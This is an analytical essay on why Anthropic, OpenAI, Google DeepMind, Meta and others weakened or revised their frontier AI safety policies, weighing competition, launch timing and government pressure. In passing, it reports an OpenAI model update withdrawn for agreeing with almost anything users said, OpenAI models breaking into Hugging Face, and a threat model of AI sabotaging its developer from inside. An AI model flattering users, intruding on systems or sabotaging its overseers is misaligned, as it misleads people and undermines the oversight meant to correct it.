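Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They write that "the collective action problem is real" and largely agree with Anthropic's justification. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and actually pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge and later use the exception for competitors' behaviour, which would tempt it to argue that it was adding very little risk even when it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third option because they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment that nobody will follow.

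Williams and Freund still worry that without the pledge, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the pledge would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and keeping it would have shown convincingly that the company took the danger seriously. They don't think a Risk Report that calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies the release will have the same effect. They were less worried about this than some other critics, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

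They also fear that other companies will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything in return. Competition would then work differently than in Kaplan's account, because a company would be responding to a competitor's policy document, whether or not that competitor had gained ground in the market.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is much angrier about the broken promises but takes a similar view of the cause. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic cut back its commitments because of competitive pressures. He thinks this "oversimplifies the situation" but "doesn't seem wrong". He credits Anthropic for announcing the change before breaking the old rules, but worries that a company can use the existence of worse competitors to justify almost any risk.

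### Clauses about rivals

If competition shapes safety policies, one would expect to find it in their wording, and in several cases it is there. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, looked at the thirteen frameworks that existed in October 2025. They found six in which the company measures the danger of its own model, openly or by implication, against what competitors have already released:

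- Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds, or had already done so, without equivalent protection.
- OpenAI had its competitor clause of April 2025.
- Google DeepMind could relax security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security.
- Meta counted a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not be possible without that particular model.
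- Microsoft considered how much a model adds to what people can already do with available tools, including models that anyone can download.
- Amazon asked whether a model gives substantially more help than existing research and tools, which may include other companies' models.

These provisions are based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. If a dangerous capability is already freely available elsewhere, safeguards on one more model do little to protect anyone. Williams and colleagues find this intuitively reasonable, but they think a company would struggle to apply it correctly. It would have to judge a competitor's capabilities and safeguards from outside, then show that lowering its own safeguards would not raise the total risk. In May 2025, Anthropic was unsure whether even its own model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed a threshold.

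Total risk can also rise when every company is only matching the others. More people may use badly protected models, and they can combine two models with different strengths. Small increases that each seem acceptable can add up, or one company's retreat can lead several others to retreat at once. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor has had more deaths.

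Meta, Microsoft and Amazon included these provisions in their first published frameworks, so their cases are weaker evidence about why companies change their policies. The other three companies added or broadened theirs in revisions. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency" and only in consultation with governments, and the company broadened it in October 2024. Google DeepMind's first framework had no such provision, but in February 2025 the company added a sentence making its adoption of the protocols partly dependent on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI added its provision in April. Within about six months, the three companies that had published the earliest frameworks all gave themselves more room to respond to competitors.

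None of the six companies wrote that it feared a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic and OpenAI justified their clauses by the small amount of risk they would be adding, and the other four gave no detailed justification. Williams and colleagues think it plausible that companies also worry about losing ground, but don't claim to have found this motive in the documents. Four months later, Anthropic included the argument about falling behind in version 3.0 of its safety policy.

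### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI's competitor clause was part of a broader revision. The company had previously promised to release only models that posed a medium risk or less with safeguards in place. According to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, Fortune), it would now consider releasing high-risk models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. It also stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and said it would instead address this through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its products.

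Critics blamed competition within a day of OpenAI's revision. FLI's Max Tegmark said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of OpenAI, said that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions. Both were reacting mainly to a sentence about what OpenAI might do in future. That sentence shows that the company wanted to be free to respond to rivals, but not that a rival's behaviour caused the revision.

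Competition is an obvious explanation for the clause, but a less obvious one for the revision's removal of persuasion. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI defended that removal to Goldman and Kahn, arguing that persuasion is a less clear-cut risk than help with weapons and is hard to test for before release. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, suspected that OpenAI was chasing revenue. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments by no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. He was still happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework. People who had read the document closely disagreed about whether it was a retreat and about what had caused it.

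### Weaker pause commitments at four companies

FLI concluded in its Summer 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. FLI quotes the old and new wording in the evidence sheets it gave reviewers, so the finding doesn't depend on their grades.

| Company | Earlier commitment | Later commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pauses training or delays release whenever its safety procedures fall behind | 2026: delays as needed only while it believes it has a significant lead |
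| OpenAI | 2023: releases only models at medium risk or below | 2025: halts development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards; may adjust its requirements if a rival has weaker ones |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: "would" put release or development on hold | February 2025: "may" do so; September 2025: no such commitment |
| Meta | 2025: stops development at the Critical level and does not release at the High level | 2026: develops or releases with safeguards |

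OpenAI's row is the least convincing, since FLI compares an old rule about releasing models with a new one about developing them. Google DeepMind's row is clearer. The company has dropped its commitment to stop, although it still has to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable before it releases a model to the public.

One of FLI's reviewers saw a common cause in developers' freedom to apply their rules less strictly when competitors have no similar practices, and thought this encouraged a collective race to the bottom. The text of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies does allow this. FLI's sheets for Anthropic also describe a check on the practice, which requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can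 approve it themselves.

The pattern is less consistent at the other two companies. Google DeepMind changed "would" to "may" in the same revision that made its protocols partly dependent on other companies, which supports the competition explanation. But in September 2025 it deleted both the sentence about other companies and what remained of the pause commitment, so if it was loosening its rules because of its rivals, it no longer said so.

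Meta fits this explanation even less well. The revision that removed its promise to stop also relied less on the "uniquely enable" test, the part of its framework that depended on what other companies' models could do. Meta may well have been working on the revision before Anthropic's came out, since the two were only six weeks apart and that is a short time in which to rewrite a whole framework. The timing is therefore weak evidence of the imitation that Williams and Freund had feared.

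### Whether competition is an excuse

A company that wants to drop an expensive promise has a strong incentive to blame its competitors. That explanation is hard to disprove, and it flatters the company by presenting it as a careful developer in a careless industry. Kaplan's statement shouldn't be taken at face value just because it was embarrassing to make, since admitting that Anthropic simply wanted the revenue would have been more embarrassing.

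One way to check is whether the company seeks rules that would bind everyone. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's own logic requires it to push for stronger regulation and that its efforts fall short, though they acknowledge that the political environment is difficult. Anthropic says it is still convinced that government involvement is necessary and achievable. Its new goals include a set of policy proposals that would become stricter as the risks increase.

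Another test is to look at commitments that would barely affect a company's ability to compete. Competition gives a company a reason to drop a pause that could last for years, but hardly a reason to avoid these smaller promises. Williams and Freund list some that Anthropic could have made, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or a requirement for the board to approve the release of models above a certain level. Zhu found that Anthropic had also stopped promising to keep its list of capabilities to watch, though keeping it would not have made the company lose the race. But Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which are expensive and which some competitors lack.

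Who is ahead also matters. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's models were clearly at the frontier when it changed the policy, and a leader can usually delay somewhat without falling behind. Anthropic's new commitment to delay while it has a significant lead reflects this, but Anthropic decides whether it has one.

The competitive pressure can be real even if it is also convenient for Anthropic to cite. Williams and Freund, who are outside the company, accept that it exists, and Hermle and Leicht predicted its effects before Anthropic needed an excuse. The evidence suggests that competition explains the loss of the most burdensome commitments much better than the loss of those that were easy to keep.

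### Competition can also raise standards

Anthropic originally hoped that competition would make safety policies stricter, an effect it called a "race to the top". This partly worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and some companies later adopted comparable filters to block help with biological weapons. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can help a company win customers, partners and staff, and gain more influence over future regulation.

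Competition by itself doesn't predict whether a revision will strengthen or weaken a safety policy. The explanation works only if a particular safeguard hurts a company's competitive position more than the reputation it earns helps. This is plausible for a long pause or for protection against foreign intelligence services, but much less so for publishing a report. The changes in version 3.0 fit this explanation fairly well, since Anthropic weakened its promises about pausing and future security while promising to publish more.

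Nor does the pressure always win: OpenAI did hold up work on Astra, if partly because of the break-in at Hugging Face.

### The old escape clause

A different objection is that if rivals were the problem, Anthropic could have waited and used a clause already in its old policy instead of changing the policy. Under that clause, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and thereby posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

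But the clause applied only if another company had crossed the thresholds first or was about to. Mowshowitz points out that under version 3.0 Anthropic is willing to cross them before anyone else, unless other companies have explicitly committed to hold back. A company near the front could easily be the first to reach the thresholds, and the old clause would not have helped it. This answers the objection, but it also changes the explanation. Competition is usually said to make a careful company follow a reckless one, but here the careful company wanted permission to continue even when it might be in the lead.

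The clause also raises doubts about how firm the pledge had ever been. In 2023 Anthropic called the policy a "public commitment" and said in the same sentence that it would evolve. Many people paid more attention to the first part. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic employees told Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company in advance. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, has since admitted that the company and many of its staff made the policy seem much more ironclad than was justified. If the people in charge never meant to pause alone for long, the pledge was not a binding promise, and competition in 2026 only made them spell out what they would have done anyway.

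### Why the change came when it did

Anthropic already had strong competitors when it published its first policy in September 2023. Because competitive pressure was there all along, it cannot by itself explain why the company gave way in February 2026 rather than a year earlier or later.

The payoff example partly explains the timing. The pressure to proceed may be constant, but a developer gives up more by keeping a pledge as its models approach the threshold. By early 2026, Anthropic was about to face a sacrifice that it had not faced in 2023. It wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels. According to Karnofsky, its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years, and meeting the old security requirements in that time might have meant pausing for years.

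That narrows the date to a period of a year or two, and the drafting history suggests that the change had no more sudden cause. Thomas recalled that staff had wide access to discussion of something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, and that drafts close to the final text had circulated for at least three months before publication. Rivals' releases in the winter of 2025 to 2026 therefore cannot have given Anthropic the idea, though they may have sped up the work. Karnofsky wished that the change had come much faster. Mowshowitz had confirmation that the board approved it only "very recently", when Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic could have made the change in any of the thirteen months it had been discussing it, and competition with other developers does not explain why it did so in that particular month.

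## The case that release dates and business plans set the timing

A safety rule costs a company little until it conflicts with a product, and according to the commercial timing explanation, that is when the company changes the rule. A model is nearly ready, the company can't meet a requirement that will apply to it, and somebody edits the requirement instead of postponing the launch. This could happen even at a company with no rivals, because a delay still reduces sales and disrupts plans.

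The timing explanation therefore makes narrower predictions than the competition explanation. Revisions should cluster shortly before releases, and they should change clauses that the new model would otherwise have broken. Amending a footnote might be enough.

One commenter in an online discussion in May 2025 had always assumed that if a safety policy got in the way of a release, the company would quickly revise either the policy or the tests. A change to the tests would not appear in the policy's changelog. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky's admission that Anthropic's old framework created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although Karnofsky did not believe the company had made unreasonable decisions because of it.

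### The footnote of May 2025

The best evidence that release dates set the timing is an edit Anthropic made to a footnote on 14 May 2025. The edit shortened the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security has to stop from stealing model weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3 safeguards.

The old text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", the most capable employees working on behalf of a government. The new text excluded all state-compromised insiders and "sophisticated insiders", a group that includes anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic called this "a minor revision" on its website.

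Two thresholds triggered ASL-3 security, and Anthropic argued that neither called for protection against these people. The first covered biological and chemical weapons, where Anthropic considered a jailbreak that unlocks the model for many users more likely than theft. The second covered models that can do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the danger there was generally that a model would sabotage the company from inside, which could happen without anyone stealing it.

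Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, disagreed about both the size of the change and the reasons for it. Outsiders did not know how many employees had the access in question, but he guessed it could be a large share. If so, he doubted that Anthropic was well protected even against organised cybercrime groups, because they commonly hack an employee and use that person's access.

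Greenblatt also thought Anthropic had underrated the danger of theft. Someone might steal a model for its commercial value, and it could then spread to people who want weapons. A less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research. ASL-3 security also has to suffice until a model reaches the next set of thresholds, which Greenblatt considered extremely high. The weaker standard could therefore end up protecting models far more powerful than Opus 4.

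His most serious suspicion concerned the days before the edit. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could no longer rule out that a model had reached the threshold. If its defences met the new standard but not the old one, it might have been breaking its own policy until it changed the text. Greenblatt listed several ways in which it could have stayed within the rules:

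- it had temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep up
- it deleted any copies of the weights outside secure storage until the new text took effect
- a late security assessment found a weakness, and it used stopgaps until the edit
- it reached its decision about the model's capabilities only after 14 May, which he hoped was not the case

AI Lab Watch attributes the change more firmly in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), writing that Anthropic added the exclusion just before it had to meet the standard, "presumably because Anthropic couldn't meet the old standard". AI Lab Watch infers this from the dates and gives no other evidence.

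An innocent explanation also fits these dates. People read a rule most closely when they are about to apply it, so staff preparing the launch may have noticed that the footnote required more than anyone had intended and edited it that same week.

Anthropic had at least two earlier opportunities to notice that the insider requirement was too broad, which makes its explanation harder to believe. In October 2024 it clarified which attackers were in and out of scope for ASL-3 security. It also published a non-binding plan that included a programme against insider threats and an end to standing privileged access to model weights. It revised the policy again in March 2025. However, a security review may reveal problems that nobody notices while drafting a policy.

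Anthropic's other actions that week are harder to explain by the launch. It applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, without having determined that the model had crossed the threshold. A company that only wanted to release the model could have declared it safe enough without these safeguards. Greenblatt thought OpenAI's o3 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely to have crossed the same threshold, and that both had much worse protection. He was somewhat sympathetic to the view that security matters less for the biological threshold, and he praised Anthropic for explaining its changes.

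The approaching launch very probably determined when Anthropic made the edit. It may also have been the motive, but that depends on whether Anthropic's defences would have passed the old standard on 22 May, and neither the changelog nor the website note contains that information.

### The promise to define ASL-4

On the day Opus 4 came out, the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that Anthropic had dropped another commitment. In 2023, the company had promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", which would have prevented it from writing the rules for the next level while a model at that level was waiting for release. Now it was treating a model as ASL-3, and Lovely could not find a public definition of ASL-4.

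An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the company had redefined the levels as sets of safeguards in October 2024. After he published, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model is getting close to a threshold, and that these were still missing.

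Lovely asked what a commitment means if a company can retract it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson objected that Anthropic could not rewrite the policy at will. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Lovely was not reassured, partly because the Trust itself seemed to be behind on a commitment. The Trust was due to have appointed three of five directors by November 2024, but Anthropic's website listed only four directors.

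Anthropic removed the promise on 31 March 2025 and said so in the policy's changelog. It wrote that keeping the promise would "add unnecessary complexity", because capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels. Stein-Perlman quoted the passage in a forum post about the update. However, the note on Anthropic's website mentions only the replacement, a commitment to reconsider all the thresholds whenever the company moves to stronger safeguards, so readers who relied on the website would not have learned that the promise had been removed.

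The promise would have fallen due with Opus 4, so it is the sort of clause a company would remove if release dates drove policy changes. The date fits less well, since Anthropic removed the promise seven weeks before the release. The same update also changed two rules that were not about to delay Opus 4, and the launch can hardly explain those changes. Stein-Perlman regretted that Anthropic had dropped a commitment to specify its safety case for automated AI research. He was also slightly sad that research abilities would now trigger security above ASL-3 only if they dramatically accelerated AI progress.

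### What safeguards cost, and who agrees to pay

AI Lab Watch expects companies to give up expensive safeguards, with or without a launch. In August 2025 it predicted that "current plans are likely to be abandoned" because strong security is costly. At the time, only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its models against theft by states, and it did not seem to be on track. Google DeepMind planned weaker security, and only for models that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI intended to write a stricter standard later, and xAI had announced nothing about future security.

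Six months later, Anthropic turned its commitment to defend against state attackers into a recommendation for the industry. The prediction was right, but it was about competition as well as cost. AI Lab Watch also thinks that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt the highest level of security alone, partly because less careful companies would be pressuring it to move quickly. On that view, a safeguard is too expensive mainly because rivals don't have to pay for it.

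Commenting on a safety plan from Google DeepMind, Stein-Perlman wrote that the company was held back less by the quality of its safety team's work than by a lack of "buy-in from leadership to do moderately costly things". He later added that he thought the same of Anthropic. Such measures would not make a company fall behind its rivals, so if leaders refuse even those, budgets and schedules are more likely to be the obstacle than competition. But this was an outsider's impression in a forum comment, and he gave no examples.

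Security can slow down ordinary work. In the discussion of Greenblatt's post, one participant described a possible strict regime. Whenever researchers wanted to handle the weights in an unusual way, a randomly chosen colleague would have to inspect all their code and commands, and the office and data centre would have no internet connection. Because burdens like these come up every day, a company might relax the rules at any time, and the date of the change would not be enough to show that money or convenience was the reason.

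Anthropic acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that work on its new safety goals may require sacrifices from several teams and conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It also says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it has failed to reach it. AI Lab Watch believed Anthropic had done something very similar in May 2025. The assurance applies only to the goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, not to the policy itself.

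Lovely found signs of the same pressure on testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Around the same time, an OpenAI employee boasted that an update to the company's main model was its quickest yet. OpenAI withdrew the update days later because the model had begun to agree with almost anything users told it. Both episodes suggest that the release schedule determined how much time OpenAI spent on safety, though neither involved a change to the Preparedness Framework.

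### Rules that companies read narrowly at launch

The three breaches or near-breaches that Gallagher takes from the Watchtower all happened at a launch. They show in detail how a company can get around a rule without changing it.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, the same day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the safeguards that go with a High rating in cybersecurity. On page 29, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It based its defence on long-range autonomy, an ability it also said it had no robust way to evaluate. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler both concluded that the framework's wording was unambiguous. If OpenAI's reading is correct, the safeguard depends on a measurement the company can't reliably make.

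Google's updated Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance", but the company first pointed to its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro and only later mentioned others. A week after the Deep Think launch, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start. Google may well have tested the model in time and only published late, which would be less serious than skipping the tests.

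xAI's reply about its coding model, that the honesty limit did not apply to it, seems weak to Gallagher because the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks on their own. The company's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49% on the same test, just inside the limit of 50%. That could mean that xAI had started to take the limit seriously, or that it had adjusted the model until it passed.

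None of the companies rewrote its framework to make these launches possible, so the cases are only indirect evidence about revisions. If a company will stretch a rule for a launch, it is more plausible that it would also edit one. But a company that can interpret its way past a rule has less need to edit it, so vague wording may hide some of the pressure that the timing explanation predicts. Anthropic's security standard specified which people it covered, which left less room for interpretation and may be why the May 2025 change appears in the text at all.

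### Counting revisions before releases

If launches drive revisions, the May 2025 footnote should be one of several changes Anthropic made shortly before a release. A rough test is to count how many of its revisions came within ten days before a model release and compare that with the number expected by chance.

| Revision | Date | Next release | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October 2024 | 7 |
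| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 52 |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 8 |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | 42 |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | 5 |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 29 |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 2 |

The count leaves out version 3.4, from July 2026. Anthropic withdrew its newest models that June after an order from the US government and restored them on 1 July, so it is hard to say what counts as a release date around then.

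Four of the seven revisions came in the ten days before a model release. Between 22 October 2024 and 28 May 2026, Anthropic released models on twelve dates, or one every 53 days on average. A random date would have about a 19% chance (10 in 53) of falling in one of these ten-day windows. Of seven random dates, about 1.3 would fall in a window on average, and four or more would do so only about 3% of the time.

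That evidence for the timing explanation looks good, but it depends on counting Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. Without it, the average gap rises to 58 days and version 3.1 no longer counts as a hit. That leaves three hits, compared with the 1.2 expected by chance on average. Chance alone would produce three or more about 10% of the time.

Releases also came faster in 2026, about every 28 days between early February and late May, and four of the seven revisions date from that period. Adjusting for this, while still including Mythos Preview, raises the expected number of hits to about 1.9 and the chance of four or more to about 8%. The May 2025 case can't fairly count as confirmation, because it prompted the test and the ten-day window suits it.

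The content of the revisions is more informative than their number. Only version 2.2 clearly loosened a requirement that the next model was about to trigger. Version 2.0 extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, after Anthropic had completed its latest round three days late, but such a short delay hardly threatened the launch a week later.

The timing of version 3.1 is more suspicious. That version clarified that the threshold for automated AI research does not mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, which a model would have reached sooner. Five days later, Anthropic introduced its most capable model yet. Anthropic says readers had pointed out the ambiguity in version 3.0, which is believable because version 3.0 was a recent and complete rewrite.

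Version 3.3 made the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons harder to meet in one way and easier in another. The old threshold applied to models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new one requires a model that could substitute for one of the few hundred leading specialists in the world, but damage comparable to that of COVID-19 is enough. Whether the change made it easier to release Opus 4.8 two days later depends on how close that model was to the old threshold.

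The biggest rewrite, version 3.0, came a week after one model release and six weeks before the next. Upcoming models may still have influenced it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research.

Seven revisions are too few to draw a conclusion from, and a longer list might not help much, because a company that conscientiously reviews its rules before every launch would produce the same cluster of dates as one that weakens them to get a product out. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether the reviews ever make a rule stricter even when that sets back the launch.

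### OpenAI's preparedness team and its share listing

A planned stock market listing, like a product launch, can give a company commercial reasons to reorganise its safety work. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

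In *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, Constantin (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had divided the team's work among senior staff in existing teams at the end of July. The work was split by subject, with separate people responsible for biological risks and cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, but no single team now had an overview of all the risks. OpenAI reportedly called this "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). The team's head would go on to study AI systems that improve themselves, according to *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report.

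OpenAI denied the main claim on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety. Constantin noted in an update that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that the division of work by subject was not in dispute. She also admitted that The Next Web should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether specialists spread across several groups still count as a team.

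The evidence that the listing caused the change is weak. It consists of the timing and the word "streamlining", and the timing fits another cause just as well. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier, which might have convinced the company that safety specialists should work more closely with the people building its products. A listing could even make a company more careful, because investors can sue if it misleads them about its risks.

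The reorganisation was not a policy revision either, although OpenAI announced a revision to its Preparedness Framework on the same day as its denial. The reorganisation matters because staff have to carry out the assessments that trigger the framework's rules. A company can weaken a safety policy without changing its text by giving that work to people with less time or authority. The reports do not show that OpenAI did so.

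### Launches that Anthropic delayed

Companies do not always put launch dates first. In April 2026, Anthropic had a model that it could sell, Mythos Preview, but offered it only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. Anthropic waited two months before releasing Claude Fable 5, a related model with additional safeguards. Mythos Preview still brought publicity and large customers, so Anthropic did not give up everything that a launch would have earned.

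Anthropic went further on 30 November 2026, when it stopped the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company had released Claude Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier, and a pause does the least commercial harm just after a launch. The pause will be a stronger test of the timing explanation if it lasts until customers start to leave for newer models elsewhere. Anthropic's chief executive does not seem to think that goodwill is enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the pause, Amodei (2026) wrote that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

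## The case that government and politics drive the changes

Only a government can require a developer to hold a model back, but people who blame politics for a change to a safety framework can mean any of three other things. A government that buys a company's models may threaten to stop buying them. A legislature may fail to pass rules that the company had been counting on. Or it may pass a law that penalizes the company for breaking its public promises.

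Each of these causes would change a policy's text differently. A company that gives in to a customer would likely change the rule the customer objected to. One that has given up waiting for regulation would likely drop the promises it could keep only with a government's help. One that fears penalties would likely cover everything the law requires but promise as little as possible.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

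Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks, and by early 2026 it had a $200 million Pentagon contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in which the military reportedly used Claude, apparently caused some of the friction. Fortune (2026) relays a report that Anthropic asked its partner Palantir how the military had used the model, and that Palantir told the Pentagon about the question.

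The dispute came to a head within a week:

- On Tuesday 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until Friday to lift the restrictions. Otherwise the Pentagon might cancel the contract, declare the company a "supply chain risk", or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private companies in the name of national defence. Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy the same day.
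- On Thursday 26 February, Amodei refused. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He also noted that two of the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to national security.
- By Saturday 28 February, according to Fortune (2026), the talks had failed and President Trump had ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic.

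Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* emphasized the coincidence of timing on the Tuesday. It called the Pentagon's campaign the elephant in the room, which neither Anthropic's announcement nor Jared Kaplan's interview with TIME had mentioned. Engadget did not claim to know that the campaign had caused the policy change, and it also suggested that Anthropic's ethics might be becoming less clear-cut as its valuation rose.

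Other news outlets reported the two stories together without connecting them so closely. Fortune attributed the policy change to staying competitive. In an early version of *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, carried by CP24 (2026), the CNN reporters Duffy and Eadicicco wrote that a connection was "not clear". They later replaced this with a statement from a source familiar with the matter that the change was "separate and unrelated" to the Pentagon talks. That denial carries less weight because the source is anonymous. In the comments they quote, Anthropic's spokesperson defends the new policy as the company's strongest on transparency and does not mention the Pentagon.

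The better argument against a connection is that the Pentagon had not asked for this change. It wanted Anthropic to lift two restrictions on how the military could use Claude. The pledge that Anthropic dropped concerned when it would stop training or releasing its own models, and dropping it did not let the Pentagon use Claude for surveillance or weapons. News reports called both sets of rules "safeguards", which made it easy to assume that Anthropic had lifted the restrictions. Two days after dropping the pledge, Anthropic refused to lift them, at the risk of losing its contract and being blacklisted by the government.

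The drafting history also suggests that Anthropic was planning the change before it received the ultimatum. Karnofsky says he had been pushing the company to make the change for about a year. Anthropic also published its first Risk Report and Frontier Safety Roadmap with the policy, and it could hardly have written them in response to an ultimatum delivered that day.

Some observers with no obvious reason to protect Anthropic also explained the policy change by something other than government pressure. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told CNN that the change reflected confidence in the product, not military pressure, according to SouthGATV's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* covered the two stories in the same issue but attributed the policy change to fear of falling behind. It described a vicious cycle in which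 looser commitments speed up AI development, which encourages further loosening.

The Pentagon may still have affected the exact date. The board approved the policy shortly before publication, when the dispute was already under way, and someone may have wanted to announce it before the dispute got worse. But nobody has produced evidence of this, and it would explain at most a few days or weeks of a process that took a year.

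### Regulation that did not arrive

The political reason Anthropic gives for version 3.0 is government inaction. When it wrote the first policy in 2023, Anthropic expected to adopt stronger safeguards itself when its models reached a capability threshold, and to use its test results to persuade other developers and governments to act. For the most dangerous capabilities, it hoped to work with governments on safeguards that no company could build alone.

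By February 2026 the company had concluded that this part of the plan was not working. It wrote that government action on AI safety had "moved slowly" and that policymakers now put competitiveness and economic growth first. In a similar explanation to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

This accounts fairly well for what Anthropic dropped and what it kept. The ASL-3 safeguards, which it had managed to build on its own, stayed in force. The promises that went were mostly about future models, and some of them needed outside help. The clearest case is protection against theft by the most capable states. The RAND report that Anthropic cites expects that such protection "will likely require assistance from the national security community". A company with no competitors at all would still have needed that assistance,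 so here the absence of government help is a separate cause from competition. (In the week Anthropic gave up the commitment, the national security community was threatening to blacklist it.)

For the pause pledge, the two causes are much harder to separate, since binding rules would have made rivals pause too.

The lack of regulation also fits the timing of the rewrite's start better than its finish. Karnofsky thinks hopes for strong regulation were close to their peak when Anthropic released its first policy, shortly before the first international AI safety summit and President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite the following month. The timing suggests a connection, but he had also just joined Anthropic full-time with the policy as his main job. He says the poor prospects for regulation were already well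 known by 2026 and did not prompt the revision.

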